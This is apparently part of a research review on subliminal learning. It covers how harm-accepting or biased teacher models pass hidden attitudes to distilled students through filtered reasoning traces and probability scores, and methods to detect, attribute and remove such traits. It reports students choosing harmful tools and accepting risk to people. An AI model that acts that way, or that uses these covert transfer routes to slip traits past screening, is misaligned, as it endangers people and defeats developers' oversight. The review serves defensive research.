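Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise the main objection in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, which attributes the transfer to the fine-tuning method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, which uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions it can change in each weight matrix. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

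The transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student trained under Qwen's default system prompt, from a teacher with a preference for wolves, named wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before this training was 8.9%.

In November 2026, Feng, Springer and colleagues showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the pattern over ranks came from a poor choice of learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trained.

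Nief and colleagues were right that full fine-tuning transmits very little at this scale, but Feng and colleagues found that it can transmit traits when given far more data. The extra examples must be distinct, since repeating a small set didn't have the same effect. Reasoning corpora often hold hundreds of thousands of distinct traces, so full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent transmission.

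Some models hardly show the effect. In their September 2026 reproduction, van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller one in Gemma-3-4B and almost none in Ministral-8B. Ministral did not pick up preferences for animals, actors or politicians from either numbers or chess moves. Even Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred them. The researchers don't know why Ministral differs.

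### Harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers

Preferences for animals matter little in themselves, and number lists are not reasoning traces. *Imprinting*, an October 2026 study by Tang and Yen, is much closer to what a developer does with a pool. Tang and Yen gave teachers opposite attitudes to harm, had them answer ordinary science questions, filtered the answers for correctness and trained other models on the answers that remained.

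The harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers were versions of Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B trained on 22 short scenarios, each with two possible endings. One scenario begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding teacher learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. During training, the method pushed each teacher's activations towards the opposite ending, so that the attitude would persist under pressure. A control teacher learned 22 neutral habits in the same format, such as giving distances in metres.

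To measure the attitude, Tang and Yen used ManagerBench, a set of scenarios in which a model running an operation must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Harm avoidance is the share of scenarios in which the model takes the safer option. The original Qwen3-32B scored 50.6%, the harm-accepting version 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version 56.3%. The teachers' scores on knowledge, instruction following and refusal of harmful requests did not change significantly.

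The teachers then answered 16,364 STEM questions with step-by-step reasoning. Tang and Yen kept a question only if the original model, both altered versions and the control each got it right at least once, which left 6,943 for the Qwen teachers. Each student trained on one correct answer per question from a single teacher. None of the data contained a harmful request or a refusal. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Only Granite is outside both teachers' families, but every student had a different base model from its teacher.

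The table gives harm avoidance in percent, with the students reasoning before they chose.

| Teacher family | Student | Before training | Unaltered teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
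| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
| | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

With the Qwen teachers, all three students adopted their teacher's attitude. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 31% of the time after learning from one teacher and 59% after learning from the other, a gap almost as wide as the one between the teachers. Both students became much better at the science questions, by about the same amount, so a developer could not have used accuracy to tell which teacher had written the data.

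The 27.7-point gap is at the high end. When Tang and Yen repeated the training with two more random seeds, the gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The harm-avoiding teacher's students were also less willing to accept damage to property when no person was at risk, so some of their apparent concern for people was general caution.

The harm-accepting Qwen teacher did not make any student significantly worse than before training, and Ministral and Granite became somewhat more careful. The unaltered teacher had made all three students more careful, and the harm-accepting teacher mostly removed that gain.

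The Mistral teachers had less influence, although their own attitudes differed by 27 points. Granite showed practically no difference between them. Tang and Yen don't explain why, but the result is a good reason not to expect the same effect from every pairing.

Students of different teachers showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with openly harmful requests. This doesn't show that students can't inherit a teacher's tendency to refuse, because the altered teachers all refused at about the same rate and so had no difference to pass on.

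A test closer to real use gave mixed results. Each student had to finish a task with software tools while the legitimate tool kept failing and a harmful one was available. When the harmful tool had an openly harmful name, the Granite student taught by the harm-accepting teacher picked it in 74.7% of the scenarios where it used any tool, compared with 68.1% for the one taught by the harm-avoiding teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 30.6% and 25.5%. But the Granite result depends on how unfinished scenarios are scored.

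### Transfer through scores alone

The attitude also passed to students that were not trained on any text written by the teachers. Tang and Yen had Qwen2.5-7B and Granite write their own answers to the same 6,943 questions, and used the Qwen3-32B teachers only to score those answers, as in on-policy distillation. Granite splits text into tokens differently from Qwen, so for that pair Tang and Yen compared probabilities over the shortest stretches of text where both models' token boundaries lined up.

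Averaged over three runs, harm avoidance was 28.4% for the Qwen2.5-7B student scored by the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% for the one scored by the harm-avoiding teacher. Granite's figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are less than half the size of those from written answers, but they had the same direction in every run. Tang, Anand and Paulo similarly found that a preference for bears passed through scores in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

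This probably happens because the teacher's scores also cover words the student never wrote. A teacher with a preference for bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in many contexts, and a student that matches the teacher's full set of probabilities learns this directly. When Tang, Anand and Paulo removed animal names from the loss, most of the transfer disappeared. A developer who screens only the text in on-policy distillation can therefore miss the preferences that the probabilities pass on.

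### Attempts to remove the trait

Tang and Yen tried three ways to reduce how much the student inherits from its teacher. The first was to leave divergence tokens out of the training loss. These are the tokens in an answer that the teacher that wrote it would choose but the opposite teacher would not. About 2% of tokens met this definition, and nearly all of them were ordinary words, punctuation or formatting.

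| Student | Gap, nothing masked | Gap, random 2% masked | Gap, divergence tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Masking those few tokens removed well over half of Granite's gap and more than a quarter of Qwen2.5-7B's, without significantly reducing accuracy on the science questions. The rest of the signal must come from elsewhere, or from differences too small to change the word a teacher model rates most likely.

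The words most typical of the harm-accepting teacher's divergence tokens include "spread", "round" and "highlights", and those of the harm-avoiding teacher include "hold", "outcome" and "alone". Nearly all of these words, or close forms of them, appear in the endings the teachers had learned from the 22 scenarios. The teachers may therefore have carried words from that training into their physics answers, and the students may have learned the attitude partly from those words. Tang and Yen don't test this.

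Masking would also be hard to apply to an ordinary pool of teachers, because it needs a second version of each teacher that differs only in the unwanted trait. If a developer compared DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B instead, most of the divergence tokens would reflect general differences in style.

Rewriting was less effective. Each of the three untrained students paraphrased the Qwen teachers' answers, and new students trained on the paraphrases. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher still produced the more careful student. The paraphrases kept over 90% of the words at divergence positions, so a more thorough rewrite might do better. The rewriter can also add its own bias. After training on Ministral's paraphrases, Qwen2.5-7B was at least ten points less harm-avoiding than before, even when the harm-avoiding teacher had written the original answers.

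The third approach was to train the model further after distillation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Tang and Yen tried it with general safety examples and with examples written to resemble ManagerBench, and compared both with ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers. The table again gives harm avoidance in percent.

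| Student | Later training | Unaltered teacher | Harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6 | 31.0 |
| | DPO, general safety | 52.1 | 39.3 |
| | DPO, similar scenarios | 54.0 | 38.9 |
| | Fine-tuning on safe answers | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7 | 28.1 |
| | DPO, general safety | 72.5 | 65.5 |
| | DPO, similar scenarios | 62.6 | 55.0 |
| | Fine-tuning on safe answers | 7.6 | 4.1 |

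Both kinds of DPO made every student more careful, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher remained less careful. For Granite this may not matter much in practice, since the worse student ended up much more careful than the better one had been before DPO. Fine-tuning on safe answers made all four students far less careful and lowered their accuracy, so something was probably wrong with the data or the settings.

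Banning the tokens that carry a trait can move the trait to other tokens. In *A balloon effect* (2026), Kim and Choi told a teacher that it loved snails and asked it for lists of numbers. When they banned every digit, it wrote "Snail", and when they banned the name, it wrote fragments such as "snai". Banning only the digit that the trait had made too common often caused the trait to show up in a different digit. The widest ban still cut how much of the trait a student learned to about a quarter. Kim and Choi also halved the transfer by altering the small set of the teacher's components that writes the trait into its output, but this requires access to the teacher's weights and knowing which trait to look for.

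### Why the attitude crossed between families

These results seem to conflict with the finding that subliminal learning needs a shared base model. None of Qwen3-32B's three students shares its base model, yet all three picked up its attitude. One was Ministral-8B, the same release in which van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no subliminal learning, even when its teacher was a copy of itself.

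The most likely explanation is the difference in the data. In a list of numbers, the link between a digit and an animal exists only inside one model. A worked solution uses words, whose meanings are roughly the same across models. A harm-accepting teacher might stress efficiency slightly more often or move on from caveats slightly sooner. No single answer would look suspicious, but a student from any family could learn from the accumulated differences across 6,943 answers.

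The rewriting results fit this account. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling or paraphrasing the number data destroys the signal, whereas the attitude in the science answers survived paraphrase by three different models. Feng and colleagues describe a similar case called phantom transfer, in which a preference, such as a liking for the United Kingdom, passes between model families through filtered answers to everyday requests. Later work found that people and model judges could often still spot faint traces of the preference in those answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues gave Llama teachers the majority opinions of particular political, religious or educational groups. These opinions passed to small Qwen, OLMo and Llama students through task data that contained no opinion questions.

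Other differences may have contributed. The number experiments usually use a prompt to give the teacher its trait, whereas Tang and Yen used training. Their students also reasoned before choosing, so a small shift in emphasis could change the decision more easily than it could change a one-word answer about animals.

Meaning can't fully explain the transfer, because model family still matters when the data are ordinary text. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) trained OLMo-2-7B on harmless-looking text from biased generators. Text from an OLMo generator raised the student's bias score by 13.5 points, while text from a Llama generator lowered it by 2.7. Traits may pass both through meaning, which any model can pick up, and through quirks that only closely related models share. To separate the two, a researcher could have the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers write only number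 lists, then train the same three students on those lists. If the gap vanished, it had come from the meaning of the words.

### Ordinary teachers

Tang and Yen deliberately made their teachers as different as possible in one respect. No developer would knowingly choose a teacher that accepts harm, and two ordinary models may differ less than these teachers did. Tang and Yen also trained every student with LoRA, which makes subliminal learning more likely, so the effect could be smaller under full fine-tuning.

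Their tables contain a rough comparison of ordinary teachers, though they don't present it as one. Unaltered, Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios and Mistral-Small in 36.8%. All three students avoided harm more often after learning from Qwen than from Mistral, by 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 14 for each of the others. These gaps are about as large as some of those between the deliberately altered teachers.

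This comparison is much less controlled. The two families' answers differ in length, style and quality, the filter may have kept different questions for each, and Qwen2.5-7B also learned more science from the Qwen answers. A student that reasons better may notice the risk to people more often. But a developer who picks a teacher for its mathematics gets all these differences together. Whatever the cause, the choice between two respectable teachers changed how often the students put people at risk, and a developer could not have predicted this from the science questions.

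## How mixing teachers changes what is inherited, and how to test for it

Each student in Tang and Yen's study learned from a single teacher. In a pool, several teachers influence the same student, and their traits may conflict or coincide. The simplest guess is that the student's score on a test of a trait will be the average of the single-teacher students' scores, weighted by each teacher's share of the pool. The same kind of average came close to predicting accuracy in random mixes.

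Suppose four teachers supply equal shares of the traces. Students trained on any one of the first three would avoid harm in 45% of test scenarios, and a student of the fourth in only 25%. The weighted average predicts 40% for a student trained on the pool, so mixing would reduce the fourth teacher's effect from 20 points to 5. If a student of any of the four would score 25%, the pooled student would too, because no teacher's traces would raise the score. It might score lower, since the pool contains more distinct examples of the trait than any one teacher's traces do. An average can also hide differences between contexts. A student might score 45% when it writes code and 25% when it chats, but a test that mixed the two would report a score in between.

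Researchers have tested dilution more directly than the other effects of mixing teachers. They have also studied shared traits by varying how many sources in a pool carry the same harm. But no published study seems to have pooled reasoning traces from several model families and measured which of the teachers' traits the student inherits.

The evidence for a split by context comes mainly from students with one teacher. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on reasoning traces for school mathematics and common-sense questions, generated by the same model with a system prompt describing a love of some animal. The student seldom named the animal when asked for its favourite, but did so more often when the question ended with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Nief and colleagues' wolf-loving student depended on its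 system prompt in much the same way. A developer who assigns code to one teacher and chat to another gives the student clear cues about which teacher to imitate, so a split seems quite likely in pools like NVIDIA's.

### Pools with one, two or three harmful sources

The closest experiment to a controlled pool is in *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned six copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same useful task, working out what a user wants from a short request. They also trained three of the copies on harmful answers to 7,049 medical prompts, and the other three on benign answers to the same prompts. They then combined these models four at a time and collected five replies to each of 16 new medical questions. The table gives the percentage of replies that were harmful.

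| Way of combining four sources | One harmful | Two harmful | Three harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union training | 21.3 | 23.8 | 42.5 |
| Averaging the copies' parameters | 6.3 | 23.8 | 36.3 |
| Consensus, lowest probability | 10.0 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Consensus, changes shared by all four | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Consensus, support from any three | 1.3 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

On their own, the harmful copies gave harmful replies 54% of the time on average, and the benign copies 4%. The weighted average therefore predicts 17%, 29% and 41% for union training. The actual figures were 21%, 24% and 43%, a good fit given that each is based on only 80 replies.

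This was a favourable case for simple dilution, because the harm was visible in the text and every prompt with a harmful answer also had a benign one. A hidden trait may follow a different curve. The three harmful copies trained on the same data with different random seeds, so the last column shows the effect of giving one bad dataset more weight. Three independent teachers with the same flaw might have a different effect.

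Averaging parameters looked better than union training when one source in four was harmful. But in another of Narang and colleagues' experiments, where five of six sources were harmful, averaging gave 43 harmful replies out of 320 and union training gave 28. They averaged the copies only once, whereas Merge-of-Thought does so over repeated rounds, but the result is a further reason not to rely on averaging to remove a teacher's quirks.

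Hidden traits also fade when the data carrying them are mixed with neutral data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) took 10,000 lists of numbers from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. They replaced varying fractions of these with either random numbers or lists from the same model without the animal prompt. The student's preference for the animal grew with the share of biased lists. The eagle data were an exception, because students began answering "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal.

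That experiment mixed one teacher's data with neutral data, and the teacher and student shared a base model. It doesn't show what happens when a second teacher has a competing preference, or when the neutral data comes from a different model family.

### Keeping only what the sources agree on

The three consensus rows in the table come from a method that Narang and colleagues propose for removing traits without knowing what they are:

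1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the student's base model on each source's data.
2. Give every copy the same prompt and the same text so far. Combine their probabilities for the next token with a rule that favours agreement, sample a token, and repeat until the response is complete.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on these new responses.

The simplest rule takes the lowest probability that any copy gives a token $v$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

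$$p(v) = \frac{\min_i\, p_i(v)}{\sum_u \min_i\, p_i(u)}$$

Suppose a user asks how to lose weight quickly. The base model and three benign copies would each write "fasting" next with probability 0.02, and a harmful copy would write it with probability 0.40. Averaging the four copies' probabilities gives 0.115, nearly six times the base model's figure. Taking the lowest of the four instead gives 0.02 before rescaling.

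A stricter rule compares each copy with the base model and changes a token's probability only if every copy moved it in the same direction, and then only by the smallest of those changes. Here three copies haven't moved "fasting", so it keeps its original 0.02. A looser rule takes the third-highest of the four probabilities, so a token gets a high probability only if at least three copies give it one.

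The strict rule kept harmful replies to 5% or less, both in its own output and in students trained on that output, even when three of the four sources were harmful. Those students' accuracy on the useful task rose from 66% before training to between 86% and 88%. The looser rule failed when three sources shared the harmful behavior. No rule of this kind can remove a trait that every source shares, because it measures only whether the sources agree.

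Narang and colleagues also tried the method on hidden preferences. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on number lists from a panda-loving teacher and another on lists from an eagle-loving teacher. Both copies also learned to end replies with a joke. The consensus student's excess preferences for the two animals totaled 0.55 percentage points, and it ended 86% of its replies with a joke. Union training kept more of both preferences.

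None of these experiments used reasoning traces from several model families. The method might still work on such a mix, because it combines the probabilities of copies that all start from the student's base model, whichever model wrote the traces. But the copies have to agree on exact tokens. When one source introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and another with "Humor:", the lowest-probability rule produced either label in only 5 of 128 replies. Adding a step that matches continuations of similar meaning raised this to 111. Exact matching could be a bigger problem for traces by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which differ far more than those two labels do.

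Requiring all sources to agree also removes skills that only some of them teach. When three of four sources taught the joke, it appeared in none of 128 replies under the lowest-probability rule, but in 104 under the three-source rule. A solution method that only one teacher uses would presumably be lost too.

### Recovering a trait as a prompt

In these mixing experiments, the researchers knew which traits to measure because they had planted them. A developer with an ordinary pool doesn't. Hu, Koyejo and Potts's method, SALVE (search-aided latent verbalization), tries to put a trait into words using only the training data. It looks for the system prompt $s$ that makes the data most probable under the original model:

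$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\bigr]$$

If the same model wrote the data under a prompt $s^*$, this expected loss is a constant plus the divergence between the model's outputs under $s^*$ and under $s$. The divergence is zero when $s = s^*$, so the true prompt gives the lowest loss. Nobody can search every possible prompt, so SALVE approximates:

1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the tokens of the system prompt would go, and train them to fit the data. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
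2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it express the vectors in words.
3. Build up a readable prompt one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, sample 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts, and keep the four results that best fit 256 training examples.

A sentence-by-sentence search recovered 20 prompts from number lists written by Qwen teachers with a preference for one animal, and 18 of them named the right animal. Picking the best of many complete prompts also succeeded 18 times, so searching sentence by sentence wasn't essential. Seven other search methods, including asking GPT-5.4-mini to propose candidates, never found a prompt that named the right animal.

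SALVE did much worse when a trained steering vector gave the teacher its trait, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, the search tried a prompt that named the animal, but a different prompt fitted the data better. Real teachers mostly get their traits from training, so they are probably closer to this harder case.

A trait can be recovered from training data even if the student doesn't acquire it. SALVE found animal preferences in data that barely affected Llama students. But the same kind of data did affect those students when Hu, Koyejo and Potts added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent its input tokens. A developer who changes the training recipe should therefore repeat any test for inherited traits.

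Some evidence suggests that SALVE works across model families. Researchers used a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to select, from about 740,000 existing preference examples, the 25,000 pairs that best fitted a sycophantic or malicious prompt. They then ran SALVE on this data with five models, including a Llama and a Qwen. For almost all of them, at least one of three attempts recovered the trait. The recovered prompts could also contain invented details, such as a sycophantic prompt that turned to judging people's carbs.

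None of these tests used a pool of several teachers. Since one prompt tends to capture only the most prominent feature of a dataset, it makes sense to run SALVE on each teacher's traces separately. Even then, the most prominent feature of a teacher's traces may well be their style.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

Egan and colleagues search for unknown traits in the student's parameters. One teacher writes data for several unrelated tasks, and a separate copy of the student trains on each dataset. The copies learn different skills, but each should pick up the teacher's trait to about the same degree.

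Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in parameters after training on dataset $j$, $\bar{\Delta}$ the average change, and $S$ the matrix that describes how the changes vary around that average. The method, called STIFLE, estimates the direction of the trait as

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}$$

When a trait and a skill vary independently, this amounts to dividing each one's average by its variance. Suppose three datasets move the student by 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05 along a trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill. The trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.005, a ratio of 200. The skill has an average of 6 and a variance of about 10.7, a ratio of 0.56. The estimate points almost entirely along the trait, even though training changed the skill six times as much on average.

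Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, from number lists to news summaries, estimating the direction from nine tasks and applying it to the tenth. In the examples they highlight, removing the right amount of that direction brought the student's animal preference back to normal without harming its work on the task. Pushing the model much further along the direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, and pushing it even further produced nonsense. A developer can use this method to discover a trait without guessing it first.

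The method returns a direction whether or not the teacher has an unwanted trait. It also assumes that the trait affects every dataset about equally, which might not hold for behaviour that depends on a trigger. All the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student, with LoRA training.

A developer with a pool of teachers would do best to run STIFLE on one teacher at a time. If it were run on copies trained on different teachers, it would search for whatever all of those teachers pass on. That could be a shared bias, but it could equally be the habit of writing long reasoning.

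### Tracing a student to its teachers

Sometimes it is unclear which models were the teachers, as with a published dataset of uncertain origin. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a method called SCOUT to identify a student's teacher from the student's text alone. SCOUT replaces each word with a part-of-speech tag and counts sequences of three to five tags. Qwen3-8B, for example, overuses the tag patterns behind phrases such as "let me think".

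SCOUT then measures how close the student's patterns are to those of each candidate teacher. To correct for candidates that resemble every model, it compares the student's distance from each candidate with that candidate's distances from the other candidates. If no candidate stands out, it abstains.

The main test used 12 public models descended from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Most of the 12 had since gone through further training without R1's text. SCOUT traced all 12 to DeepSeek-R1 on each of four sets of prompts. The earlier classifier from *Who Taught You That?* traced 9 on mathematics prompts but only 1 on conversation prompts.

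A second test used two groups of 19 small students, one trained on mathematics and the other on conversation. Each student had one of three known teachers. SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 students in the mathematics group and 15 in the conversation group. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, it never named another teacher instead. But SCOUT was less accurate at deciding when to abstain if the teacher was new. On mathematics, it made 74 of 76 decisions correctly when its threshold had been set using the same teachers, and 58 when it hadn't.

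Accuracy in identifying the teacher also drops sharply when the list of candidates includes its close relatives. Later fine-tuning on another source can completely hide an earlier teacher, which could easily happen when a student trains on a pool of traces in stages. Failing to find a teacher therefore doesn't show that the developer never used it.

Jang and colleagues study one student with two teachers. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes, and its instruction data included responses from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Instruction training moved its syntax closer to both, and the resemblance persisted in four later versions. However, the researchers already knew both teachers and measured the resemblance to each. SCOUT normally outputs one candidate or none, so it can't yet list a student's teachers or estimate how much each contributed.

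Agents can also be identified by their actions. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared how ten coding agents search, read, edit and test, and could match an unseen run to the right agent 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. Some of that accuracy probably reflects the software around the models, because the agents used four different frameworks. A student distilled from Claude 3.7 was about half as far from its teacher as other pairs of models were from each other, so students seem to inherit working habits too, at least from a single teacher.

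Attribution can help check where traces came from, but it measures habits of writing or working. A student can use syntax similar to a teacher's without handling harm the way the teacher does.

### An audit for a pool

A developer who controls the training has a more direct test, which is to change the mix of teachers and see how the student changes:

1. Store the source of every trace, including the exact model version, the host, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the filters it passed. Do the same for any model that rewrote a trace.
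2. Before training, test every teacher on matters unrelated to the pool's tasks, such as harm avoidance, refusals, political opinions and flattery. Include neighbouring traits. Zhao and Zhong record these in a "trait-transfer matrix", which measures how much each teacher trait raises each possible student answer.
3. Train one student on each teacher's traces, one on the full pool, and one on the pool with each teacher left out in turn. Keep the problems, the number of traces and the training steps the same.
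4. Train one more student on its own correct solutions to those problems. This control shows how much fine-tuning changes the student without any outside teacher.
5. Test all of these students and the untrained one on the same scenarios, with and without reasoning, and under the system prompts that users will have.

If removing a teacher changes the pooled student's score, that teacher contributed something the others didn't. A trait that all the teachers share will remain whichever one is removed, so it shows up only in comparisons with the untrained student and the control. To check whether the student behaves differently in different contexts, the developer can ask each test question in several settings, such as a coding session and an ordinary chat, and score each setting separately.

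Testing many traits will produce false alarms. With four teachers and 20 traits there are 80 comparisons, and about four of them would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Any surprising result needs a second test on new scenarios.

### Detecting a five-point difference

In the example at the start of this section, the full pool produced a student that avoids harm in 40% of scenarios, and leaving out the fourth teacher would raise this to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ at the 5% level, a developer needs roughly

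$$n = \frac{7.85\,V}{d^2}$$

scenarios, where $V$ is the variance of the difference on one scenario. If the two students face different scenarios, $V$ is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.4875, and each student needs about 1,530. If they face the same scenarios, $V$ is roughly the share on which they choose differently. With a share of 20%, about 630 scenarios are enough.

These figures leave out the luck of training. When Tang and Yen repeated their runs with new random seeds, the gap between two students varied with a standard deviation of about 4 points. That estimate rests on three runs for each of two students, so it is very rough. With $r$ training runs per dataset, the standard error of the difference, in percentage points, is about

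$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{r} + \frac{10{,}000\,V}{n}}$$

The smallest difference a developer can reliably detect is about 2.8 times this. Testing four teachers requires ten training sets: four with a single teacher, four with one teacher left out, the full pool, and the control. The last column uses the earlier figure of 56 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter student on 5,000 traces.

| Scenarios | Runs per training set | Detectable difference | Total runs | GPU-hours |
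|---|---|---|---|---|
| 630 | 1 | 12 points | 10 | 560 |
| 630 | 3 | 8 points | 30 | 1,680 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 7 points | 30 | 1,680 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 5 points | 80 | 4,480 |

The developer can avoid most of the 80 runs by starting with the single-teacher students, where dilution hasn't shrunk the difference. The fourth teacher's student is 20 points less careful than the others, so one run per teacher and one for the control would probably be enough to detect that gap. The developer could then train eight students on the full pool and eight on the pool without that teacher, to see how much of the trait remains after mixing. Both stages together take 21 runs, or about 1,180 GPU-hours.
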